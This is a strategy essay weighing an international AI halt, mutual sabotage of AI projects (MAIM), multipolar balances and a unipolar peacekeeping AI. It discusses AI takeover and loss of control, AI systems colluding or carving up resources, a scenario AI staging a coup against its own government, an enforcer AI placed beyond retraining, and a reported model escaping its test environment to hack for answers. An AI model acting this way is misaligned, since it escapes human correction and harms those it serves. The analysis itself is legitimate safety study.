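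Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor data centers and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that continuing on the current path is more dangerous, since between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That danger arises only if superintelligence can be aligned. Otherwise, those few people won't control it either, and the reason to accept the surveillance is to prevent extinction.

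### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, and they might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The council would have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either founder could prolong the halt for good or bad reasons.

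The research condition may be hard to meet. Under the limits, researchers would test their methods mostly on models far weaker than superintelligence, so their results might not show that the methods would keep working as AI became more capable. Banning work that makes AI more capable could also deprive them of the AI systems that would help most with their research. The technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, but each exception would bring back some of the danger.

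MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to a wartime alliance between rivals, which lasts only as long as the threat. Chinese Nationalists and Communists, for instance, suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But the longest of the seven alliances on MIRI's list lasted about ten years, and a halt might have to last several times as long. Those allies could also see the enemy's army, whereas a successful halt would leave no superintelligence to see, so each new government might wonder why it was giving up so much.

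A halt is therefore a durable transition only while the agreement holds. Otherwise it is a long temporary fix, which becomes durable if researchers use the time to solve alignment. Barnett and Scher seem to accept this, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt and rates its risk of a harmful permanent political order as medium. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

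The draft makes that decision more urgent by letting countries keep their chips. *Breakout time* is how long a party that cheats on an agreement needs to build a forbidden system. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen it to a decade or more. They chose to keep both so that people could continue using AI safely, and they rely on inspections and the threat of force to deter cheating.

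Even an orderly end to the halt could concentrate power. In *Alignment to Evil*, the blogger Tetraspace objects that governments would set up the halt and so would also decide how to end it. Authoritarians could capture the project that eventually built superintelligence, and if the project had solved alignment, the system would obey them. Tetraspace is somewhat reassured that rulers who fire people for bringing bad news are unlikely to solve a problem as precise as alignment. If they built superintelligence without solving it, they would not become dictators of the world, but everyone would die.

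## The case for a lasting balance among rival powers

The halt that MIRI's researchers want would create a coalition able to overrule everyone else about AI. Some people would rather no one had that power, and hope that rivals can stay strong enough to stop each other from taking over. This would keep the world multipolar without a global authority or much trust. The rivals could be states that threaten each other's AI projects, or the AI systems themselves.

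The best-known plan is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect rival states to sabotage the project before it could succeed. The name comes from the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate.

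### How the threat would work

The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do the research to design their own successors without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the country running them would get a decade of progress in a year, and a rival that started a few months behind might never catch up.

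A rival has reason to fear a country's attempt at recursive AI self-improvement whatever the result. If the country keeps control of the AI, it may use the AI to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Chinese officials who think loss of control is science fiction would still want to stop an American attempt, as would those who trust American intentions but doubt that American engineers can keep the AI under control.

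The rival would start by spying on the project and might then sabotage it secretly, so that training went badly for no obvious reason. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then missile strikes. As a last resort, it would threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missile strikes will probably be unnecessary. They want each side to explain these steps to the other in advance, because a government that recognizes a cyberattack as a warning about one project is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.

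A government that expects to lose its project has little reason to start one, so if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. The government could try burying its data centers, but underground data centers would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage them during construction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider MAIM the default because states can already sabotage each other without a treaty, but they think it needs upkeep. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, which could have tempted a well-protected country to strike first. AI powers could similarly agree not to fortify their data centers. They could also build data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot. Later, they might install jointly controlled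 off-switches. *AI 2040* uses a similar threat of sabotage to protect an existing deal, while MAIM's supporters hope the threat will help bring one about.

### Nuclear deterrence and preventive attack

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025) that nuclear deterrence is effective because a country can see the missiles coming, knows who launched them and can be almost certain that its own retaliation will succeed. In their view, AI sabotage has none of these advantages.

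Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) shouldn't be judged by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliating after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping an AI project before it succeeds. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

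The reply seems right, but it makes a less encouraging history relevant. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Iran, which did suffer sabotage, is much weaker than the United States. States may therefore be willing to sabotage weak rivals but tolerate a great deal from strong ones.

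Fear of escalation is one reason for this. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. They would also have to be confident that AI could give the United States that much power, and many officials aren't.

### Can rivals tell when someone crosses the line?

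Companies may approach an intelligence recursion gradually, which would make it hard to treat as a clear red line. AI writes some of the code, then most of it, then runs the experiments, while people check less and less of the work. Critics call this "salami slicing" because each step is too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude trained other models without human direction was arguably one such step, and it seems very unlikely that a government would respond to it with bombing.

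David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that a recursion might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But a blackout is obvious and happens on a particular day, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether gradual automation had crossed the line.

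A rival also has to know what is going on inside the project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Foreign spies have to judge a project's progress from a distance, when even developers often can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. A model can also improve considerably after its main training is over.

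Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade countries to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and detection requires the inspections. The government could instead threaten targets unrelated to AI, but other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

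The problem isn't completely circular, since intelligence agencies already spy on AI companies, whose security Hendrycks and Khoja call "remarkably lax". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also treats visibility and the ability to sabotage as things governments can increase. Partial visibility may be enough to start with, but it may also lead a frightened government to attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence itself.

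### Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers can restore an earlier version of a model after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly.

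Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American think tank, point out a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A country that gives up its AI program is about as badly off as one that loses its program to sabotage, because neither ends up with a program, so it might as well try to build one.

An invented example shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and loses 5 by attempting it, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The attempt is worthwhile if the project has more than a 5% chance of surviving, so sabotage has to work at least 95% of the time to deter it. If sabotage worked only half the time, the loss would have to be 50, or half the value of dominating the world. A country wouldn't lose nearly that much if a few of its data centers were destroyed. Abecassis likewise concludes that MAIM would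 probably need the threat of much wider attacks, which makes it more dangerous.

But a government that feared losing control of its own AI would value the attempt at much less than 100. If it thought success was as likely to kill its citizens as to make them dominant, it might not want to try. Convincing officials of that danger could deter them more than improving the sabotage would.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think MAIM has to be perfect. A determined country would still have to spend money protecting its project, and its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions. They hope it will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. *Superintelligence Strategy* also says that the standoff shouldn't last for decades. The balance of power will therefore last only if something better replaces MAIM.

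There is now a little evidence about attacks on data centers. In March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and an attack also hit a third in Bahrain. According to Georgia Tech, no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime before. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the attacks took the sites offline and disrupted services including banking and payments. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets them as part of an effort to re-establish deterrence. But *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that they did not end the region's AI ambitions.

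Even a middling military power can disable a data center, but doing so may not change the owner's plans. The strikes came during a war already under way, so we can infer little from them about how a nuclear power would react to a similar strike in peacetime. An expert quoted in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026) thought it unclear whether the strikes even counted as an escalation.

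### Should AI projects be easy to destroy?

A country could make its AI project harder to stop by spreading the work over many sites. Wildeford and Delaney expect improvements in distributed training to make this easier, and a country can rebuild destroyed data centers elsewhere. A commenter defending MAIM under their article replies that the largest projects still need huge concentrations of computers. States that value stability might agree to keep their projects concentrated, even after the technology allows them to disperse.

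*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the threat of missile strikes will be the only deterrent left. A government that wanted to express serious concern about a rival's project would then have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles.

Other strategists think resilience would be stabilizing. A country that can survive an attack has less reason to panic, just as a government with nuclear missiles on submarines doesn't have to launch at the first alarm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption, drawing on developments that calmed the nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances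 instead of threatening preventive war.

Which approach is safer depends largely on how much a lead matters. If being a year ahead brings only modest advantages, resilient projects should make everyone calmer. If it brings world domination, a rival may attack the leading project early, while it still can, or attack something else in desperation once it can no longer damage the project.

Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or building large data centers, which are easier to see and stop than a change in how a company uses its AI. But this kind of deterrence would prevent countries from developing advanced AI at all, which makes it a way to enforce a halt.

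### Many states and a shared monitor

A 2026 proposal would extend MAIM beyond the great powers and add an international organization. Under the original version, each power keeps its own project and relies heavily on its own spies. The new organization would gather most advanced computing power into a few secure facilities and develop AI there for its members. It would monitor both the training and the use of the AI. If a member broke the rules, the organization could cut off its access to the best models and eventually to computing power.

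The members could also stop the organization by shutting down its computers remotely, perhaps with the votes of only 30% of them. In an extreme case, a single country could bomb the facilities, which would be in remote areas partly for that reason. France, Britain and other European countries would start by building a coalition and announcing roughly when they would intervene against dangerous projects elsewhere. These countries would have far more say than they would in a deal between Washington and Beijing.

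The arrangement stays multipolar as long as these methods of stopping the organization work. But the organization would hold most of the world's advanced AI, and whoever captured the organization might use that AI to disable the off-switches. The voting threshold for a shutdown is also hard to set. If 30% of members can turn everything off, they can threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, and the threat becomes more serious as hospitals and factories depend more on AI. A higher threshold would reduce this danger but make it easier for a majority to protect a reckless project.

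Reaching such a balance could also be dangerous. A French warning about American data centers might harden American opinion against the plan. The proposal's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

### Why several AI systems might be safer than one

A balance among states doesn't help much if each state loses control of its AI. Supporters of multipolar AI hope people could still do reasonably well, because the AI systems would check each other. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, where each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, having many systems is better than having one as long as wars between them are rare.

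How rare war between the systems must be depends on how likely people are to do well under a single superintelligence. Suppose that likelihood is 10%, that people would do well in half of the worlds where several systems coexist peacefully, and that the chance of a ruinous war between the systems is 40%. People would then do well 30% of the time with several systems (0.6 × 0.5), and the risk of war would have to exceed 80% to cancel the advantage. If alignment is much easier, a single system might have a 90% chance of being aligned, and people might do well in 95% of the peaceful multipolar worlds. In that case, a 6% risk of war is enough to make the single system safer. The argument for many systems is therefore strongest for people who doubt that developers can align any particular one.

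The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives another reason in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). If the first superintelligence takes over the world, its makers have only one chance to align it, but if it's one of many, they can learn from its faults and align the next one better. Millidge doubts that researchers in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without having seen anything like it, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked fairly well.

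Companies would also have less reason to race, since one that came second would lose some customers but not its say in the future. A misaligned system might be dangerous but containable, like a criminal in a mostly law-abiding society, unless attack turned out to be much easier than defense.

Millidge expects the weaker systems to unite against any system that pulls ahead, as players do in strategy games. The leader might be able to beat each of them separately, but not several at once. Whether such balances last in the long run is much less certain. Millidge also describes a paradox in which defenses that stop a misaligned AI from taking over also stop an aligned one from disarming its misaligned rivals.

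The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, is more concerned with the balance among people. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak worries that reserving the most advanced AI for a small group, though it can prevent misuse, also gives that group an advantage over everybody else. Courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive branch to adapt to AI, so Barak wants them, along with journalists and ordinary citizens, to have strong AI systems of their own.

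One of Barak's scenarios begins with heavy job losses that people blame on AI. The public turns against the technology, data center construction slows, and computing power becomes scarce. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack. The US government panics and restricts new models, leaving only the AI companies and national security agencies with access to the best ones. Rumors spread about what these systems can do, and China starts a secret program. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Restricting access is also a problem for MAIM, because foreign governments can at least try out the best models when companies sell them.

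Barak accepts narrow restrictions on release that target specific, measurable risks, and he is less sure that defenders have the advantage in biology than in cybersecurity. He also hopes that democracies will keep their technological edge, so he doesn't want China and the United States to be equal.

### What if the AI systems cooperate?

The AI systems might stop competing. Millidge notes that players in a strategy game can't all win, but real AI systems could avoid a long stalemate by agreeing to divide the available resources according to their strength. People would get little from the deal unless some of the systems represented them. If the systems then acted together permanently, the outcome would be unipolar.

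Barak has a partial answer. When current models misbehave, they usually do so in ways related to the task, such as following the letter of an instruction and ignoring its purpose. They don't generally pretend to work while pursuing an unrelated goal. A second model monitoring the first therefore shares no hidden aim with it, and more monitors catch more mistakes. Barak admits that this could change as models become more capable. Using systems from different companies might make collusion less likely, though the companies copy each other's methods.

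### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, people lose much of their leverage. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence governments that no longer need taxpayers, so losses in one area could worsen losses in others.

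Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a similar process. A company that insists on human managers falls behind competitors that let AI decide. An army without AI loses to one that has it, so governments come to rely on automated defenses. Each decision saves time or money, but eventually society can't switch the systems off without wrecking its own economy. This could happen without power-seeking AI, even if every system does exactly what its owner asked.

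MAIM offers little protection against this, because nobody bids for dominance or crosses a red line. The balance of power may even speed it up. A state that fears its rivals has a strong reason to automate its factories and army as fast as they do, even if they all have equally good AI.

Competition could also change the AI systems. Millidge worries that systems that spend resources on helping people will lose out to systems that spend everything on their own growth. Suppose two groups of systems start out equal, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9% because it spends some of its resources on people. After a century, the first group would be about two and a half times as large. If AI made growth ten times faster, so that the rates were 100% and 90%, the first group would be that far ahead in about 18 years.

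People could prevent this by taxing the selfish systems or limiting their growth. Barak thinks voters will insist on such measures if AI causes widespread economic pain, as long as democracy survives. That is a reasonable hope for the next few elections, but less so later if Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments will need their voters less. A single world authority could impose limits on everyone, but rival powers would have to agree on them, and each would be tempted to automate a little faster than it had promised.

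## The case that one power will prevail, so its terms matter most

A lasting balance of power depends on rivals keeping each other in check for as long as AI keeps improving, and David Matolcsi doubts they can. In *Pause at Least After Unipolarity* (2026), he argues that the world will probably come under a stable military monopoly within the lifetime of people now alive. He finds this alarming and would prefer that countries pause AI development today. But if a monopoly is likely anyway, it matters a great deal who holds it, what they offer everyone else, and whether they stop building stronger AI once they have no rivals left to race. Matolcsi works at the European Commission's AI Office but writes in a personal capacity.

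He means a monopoly on force, which is narrower than a world government. Its holder would stop countries from attacking each other and from building more powerful AI, and would ideally leave them alone otherwise. This is still a unipolar outcome, because the holder could overrule any government on war and superintelligence.

### Why a permanent standoff seems unlikely

Matolcsi argues mostly by describing the alternative. If nobody ever prevails, hostile great powers have to keep pointing missiles at each other while their AI improves. Either no country ever gains a large enough lead to disarm the others, or every country that gains one decides not to use it. The standoff also has to survive the spread into space and the arrival of superintelligences the size of planets. Matolcsi doesn't rule this out, but he expects the balance to break eventually and leave a victorious country, a misaligned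 AI or a peaceful coalition in charge.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that one power permanently defeats the rest. The chance that this happens within 50 years is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, and at that rate it is almost certain over a long enough period.

But the yearly chance might fall. If it halved every decade as defenses and agreements improved, the total chance would never exceed about a third. A monopoly might also break up. If it had a 2% chance of doing so each year, the world would spend about half its time under one power. Matolcsi's argument therefore holds only if a monopoly is much harder to escape than a rivalry.

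Neorealists, a school of international relations scholars, have generally expected the opposite, because they think a dominant state frightens the others into combining against it. That reasoning applies to a leader whose rivals still have serious weapons, but a ruler with a true monopoly on force would have taken those away. Rivals may therefore be very bad at ending a monopoly, even if they are quite good at preventing one.

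### Does history point towards one power?

Bertrand Russell made a similar forecast in 1950. *The Future of Mankind* predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government controlling all the major weapons. None of these happened, and UnHerd (2021), among other outlets, asked what Russell had missed.

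Matolcsi thinks Russell's prediction "was not that bad". He guesses that the chance of a nuclear war or an effective world government by 2000 was about 50%. In his view, Russell wrongly expected military technology to keep changing as quickly as it had during his lifetime. Instead, the two superpowers had nuclear missiles for decades and neither learned to shoot them down reliably. If AI brings back rapid technological change, the next standoff may be less stable.

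A commenter on the essay replies that Russell expected the Soviet Union's quarrel with the West to end in atomic war once the Soviets had enough bombs, even without further inventions. The commenter also credits coordination that Russell didn't expect, such as the treaty limiting missile defenses. Matolcsi accepts that Russell was "pretty wrong", but thinks leaders gave up on winning a nuclear war partly because nobody had found a defense against one.

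Russell's failed prediction counts heavily against his confidence. If we put his confidence at 95%, he gave the actual result a 5% chance, and someone who had given his three outcomes only a 50% chance would have considered that result ten times as likely. Matolcsi is less certain than Russell and allows more time, so Russell's failure counts less against Matolcsi's view.

He also appeals to a longer trend of states merging into larger ones. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states. About seven now cover the same territory, and almost all of them belong to the European Union and NATO. But they haven't merged into one power. Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* (2023) points out that Europe has no unified defense or foreign policy, and that Beijing, Moscow and Washington talk to Paris and Berlin more than to Brussels.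 Worldwide, the number of states has grown since 1945, as empires broke up and the United Nations went from 51 members to 193. Small states often merged because they feared larger ones, but the last few great powers would have no outside enemy to push them together.

Another commenter suggests that Russell would have been right if he had predicted American primacy instead of a world government, since the United States had no serious rival in 2000. Matolcsi disagrees, saying that even then the United States couldn't easily have stopped a Chinese AI program by force, because China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have intervened. American primacy also didn't last. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) concludes that the world is probably entering a period of "unbalanced multipolarity", with several powers of unequal strength.

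The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is harder for Matolcsi to explain. The United States didn't use its atomic bombs to disarm the Soviet Union, although Russell and others wanted it to threaten or attack. A country can therefore have a large military lead and let its rivals catch up. The comparison is imperfect, because early bombs were few and a war would have killed enormous numbers of people. A leader that could disarm its rivals with almost no deaths would be more tempted to do so.

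Richard Ngo suspects that a unipolar future seems natural partly because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. It is easy to picture a single authority enforcing the rules, but much harder to describe in advance how independent powers will adjust to each other over centuries. This doesn't show that Matolcsi is wrong, but it weakens an argument that relies on the alternative seeming strange, since someone in 1950 would probably have found our own world strange too. People may also overestimate how inevitable centralization is within a single country or alliance. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* disputes that Western AI development has to end up in one project, and tentatively considers such a project harmful because it would concentrate power.

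The historical record seems too mixed to support much confidence either way. But Matolcsi's practical advice applies even if unipolarity isn't inevitable. If there is even a one-in-three chance of it, people should know what they want the dominant power to do.

### Where each plan leads

Matolcsi applies his forecast to the five plans in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project labels these plans with letters, each standing for a choice the United States could make in about 2029. Greenblatt also uses letters, but to rank scenarios by how much political will and time developers have for safety.

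| Plan | In *AI 2040* | Greenblatt's plan with the same letter | How unipolarity arrives, according to Matolcsi |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Countries halt frontier AI development | None | Slowly, or after the halt collapses |
| A | The United States and China agree to a verified slowdown | Strong international cooperation buys about 10 years | Late, and mostly by agreement |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI and spends its lead on safety | The US government secures a lead of 1 to 3 years | Probably through war |
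| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | The leading company has 2 to 9 months | Probably through war |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | A small team inside a company gets limited computing power | He gives no detailed account |

The difference is largest for Plan B. The AI Futures Project includes sabotage in its definition, but Greenblatt treats it as only one way the government might protect its lead.

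Matolcsi expects unipolarity eventually, even under Plan S. The halt might fail and give way to one of the other plans, or ordinary wars might produce a dominant state. He hopes instead that countries will slowly become so friendly that war between great powers is as unthinkable as war between France and Germany. That would be an excellent result, but calling it "unipolar" stretches the word, because neither France nor Germany can overrule the other.

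Plan A is the most peaceful of the routes that involve building much stronger AI. In its scenario, countries keep their missiles for a long time, but by the end they have handed power to trusted AI and nobody seems worried that a Russian president might launch a nuclear attack. Matolcsi asks what happened to the weapons. He doubts that all nine nuclear powers would give them up willingly, and new science could eventually let small countries build something just as destructive.

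One answer is to defend everyone so well that such weapons become harmless. Matolcsi once asked a prominent AI safety researcher how superintelligence would protect people from biological weapons. The researcher suggested living in large, comfortable bunkers for a while, and then, when Matolcsi objected, injecting everybody with protective nanobots. Matolcsi thinks voters would reject both and ask why nobody had stopped the weapons from being made. (A commenter replies that nanobots in the air might frighten people less than injections.)

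He therefore expects the coalition to prevent other countries from having such weapons, so even the cooperative plan ends with a monopoly on force. The coalition would offer to guarantee each government's sovereignty in return for disarmament and monitoring by AI, and might give nuclear powers a somewhat larger share of resources. If a government refused, the coalition would disable its arsenal, perhaps with bee-sized drones that cut the missiles' wiring.

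Plans B and C get there more violently. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says negotiations fail in his team's versions of these plans because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Matolcsi thinks a war could then destroy both countries' ability to develop AI, or convince them to stop under threat of mutual destruction, which would be a bloodier route to Plan S. If one side won, it could disarm the other and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. He hopes the winner would be as generous as the United States was to Japan after 1945, when Japan remained a country.

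Matolcsi says little about Plan D except that it is even worse. Hamamoto reports that the *AI 2040* team mostly expects companies to lose control of their AI under this plan, though one member puts the chance closer to 40%. If that happened, a misaligned AI could become the ruler, leaving nobody to negotiate terms with.

### Keeping the peace and building a successor

Matolcsi asks the same question of every plan in which people keep control: once one power is secure, why go on to build superintelligence? His answer depends on distinguishing two jobs that people might give to AI.

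A peacekeeping AI would stop anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons, and any major power from invading another. Matolcsi thinks AI about as capable as a large population of human geniuses could probably do this. It would need to be reliable, because it would watch every country and might command weapons that no army could resist. But its instructions would be fairly short, and people could understand most of its decisions.

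An AI that builds superintelligence has a much harder job, because it has to create a successor that shares people's goals and is wise enough to create another such successor, and so on up to the limits of intelligence. These successors may come to think in concepts that people can't follow. They may also become so persuasive that nobody can tell impartial advice from manipulation.

Matolcsi illustrates the gap by imagining a billion copies of an ordinary person he trusted. He thinks the copies could enforce a few basic rules without abusing their authority. Given some checks and balances, he would even consider giving that job to a collective of AIs that were as thoughtful and benevolent as the average researcher at an AI company. He would be much more afraid to let the same collective decide whether it was safe to build something smarter.

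One commenter doubts that the difference matters. The commenter argues that if people hand over that much power, a trustworthy AI can manage the rest of the transition or wisely refuse to, and they are already doomed if the AI isn't trustworthy. Matolcsi replies that there is a wide range in between, where an AI is good enough to keep a promise but not wise enough to choose the values that will shape the distant future.

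He seems right that the jobs need different amounts of wisdom, but an AI with a narrow job can still have broad power. A peacekeeper that could defeat every army could also take over, so people would have to rule out hidden disloyalty just as carefully as for a more ambitious system. The AI will also have to interpret its rules, which might mean deciding whether a new chip is a step towards superintelligence, or whether foreign soldiers entered a civil war as invaders or by invitation. A system that pursued its narrow task recklessly could do a lot of harm even if it wasn't trying to take power. This happened on a small scale when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers.

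Matolcsi admits that safely handing armies to AI would be difficult. He would prefer many roughly human-level systems working in parallel to one very superhuman mind, and thinks Plan A's extra years might be enough to make them trustworthy. Plans B and C would leave less time, and success under Plan D would take a lot of luck.

### Treaties that an AI enforces

A peacekeeping AI could also hold governments to a treaty after they change their minds, which has been a problem for every agreement so far. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems propose a treaty and a new system, called Consensus-1, to enforce it. Enforcing the treaty would be Consensus-1's main purpose and would take priority over any later order or attempt to retrain it, so a new president who wanted to cheat couldn't simply order it to ignore violations.

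To make this work, the two countries would have to agree on the rules, build the AI together and check that neither had given it a secret loyalty. They would also have to give it enough control over data centers or weapons to act on what it detected. Each country's promise would then be credible even if the other didn't trust its future leaders, because breaking it would be physically very hard.

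In the same scenario's slowdown ending, the deal is a trick. China's AI eventually betrays the Chinese government and organizes a bloodless coup that installs a pro-American one. Matolcsi counts this as a kind of war. The governments had let their AI systems design the enforcer, so the treaty could be trusted only as far as those systems could. In a variant that ends better, the enforcer does represent both governments, and the United States doesn't control the world.

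Matolcsi says that real stability requires an AI strong enough that a country can't switch off the monitoring on its own territory. Whether this makes the AI itself a unipolar power depends on how much stronger it is than the countries it monitors. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China 20% and other countries 45%. If military strength matched those shares and the other countries stayed out, an AI with a strength of 40 could stop either the United States or China alone, but the two together would have 55 and could remove it. An AI with a strength of 60 could overrule both together.

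The weaker enforcer leaves the final say with governments, provided they can still cooperate against it. A clever AI might prevent that cooperation by siding with one of them. The stronger enforcer prevents more kinds of cheating, but people can't correct it if it misunderstands the treaty. Matolcsi would let the major powers release the AI from its duties if they all agreed. But this works only if the AI chooses to comply, so an enforcer too strong for anyone to resist is a unipolar power even if its instructions are modest.

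### Stopping when nobody is left to race

Companies and governments often justify building stronger AI by saying that a rival will otherwise build it first. A power that could stop every rival would lose that justification. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the blogger Gwern asks people who want to beat China what good winning does if the winner then stands by while others catch up. Matolcsi would reply that the winner should stop the escalation and then stop itself.

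*AI 2040* resumes the climb to superintelligence much sooner, after a pause of only five years. By then, in Hamamoto's account, people have handed over so much to the AI that they couldn't shut it down. A commenter defends this schedule, arguing that five years of study could give people high confidence in the AI's loyalty, and that a longer pause might not solve the deeper problems of controlling a far greater intelligence. Matolcsi answers that five to ten years is about two election cycles, which is too little time for ordinary people to understand and consent to such a change. He suggests waiting for one or two generations to grow up in a richer and safer world, and perhaps using genetic engineering to make later generations wiser.

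In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of the scenario's authors is skeptical of a similar proposal. Raising the intelligence of most of humanity would take at least 30 years and probably much longer, and a smarter population might race to superintelligence faster. Under a secure monopoly, that population couldn't race without permission, so waiting would be safer than under a fragile treaty.

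But waiting is also risky, because the peacekeeper has to stay loyal throughout. Suppose that building superintelligence immediately carries a 30% risk of losing control, and that a century of preparation would reduce this to 10%. If the peacekeeper had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the total risk of waiting would be about 19%, since 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> × 0.9 ≈ 0.19. At 0.25% a year, the two options would be about equally dangerous. A long pause therefore needs an extremely reliable peacekeeper, even if the job is fairly simple.

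The winners may not want to pause anyway. Matolcsi expects them to be people who have enjoyed making AI more powerful and whose systems have just won a war without rebelling, though their critics predicted they would. Their AI advisers may have learned the same enthusiasm.

Matolcsi's argument could also encourage the race it is meant to end. A government that believes somebody will eventually rule has a stronger reason to make sure it is the one. Promising to pause after victory would also let it feel more justified in racing. Matolcsi tries to prevent this reading by calling his proposal a contingency plan and by asking countries to build the broadest possible coalition and offer holdouts the fairest possible terms.

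### Rulers who never step down

The opposite danger is that the pause never ends. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that if companies have to prove their AI is safe, they may not manage it for decades or even centuries, because a system could hide its intentions even under close inspection. Chips would also accumulate during the pause, so people who feared a sudden jump in capability when it ended would keep extending it. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that the result could be a permanent global tyranny.

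Matolcsi takes stagnation seriously but considers rushing more dangerous. If future generations never feel ready for superintelligence, he says, perhaps they shouldn't build it. Expert-level AI and some highly specialized systems might be enough for a future nearly as good. He also suggests setting dates in advance, such as allowing the next increase in AI capability after 100 years and sending out the first interstellar colonists after 200, unless 80% of the population votes against it. If the vote covers AI as well as colonization, the threshold is oddly permissive for someone so worried about haste, because 21% of the population could commit everyone to a dangerous experiment.

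A commenter raises the more basic problem that current political leaders or heads of AI companies would probably care more about staying in power than about improving the world. The commenter would sooner trust a reflective AI to govern. A ruler intent on keeping power could ban new technologies, independent research or even emigration, on the grounds that any of them might one day threaten the monopoly. With no foreign rivals left, the ruler could impose these bans without falling behind another country.

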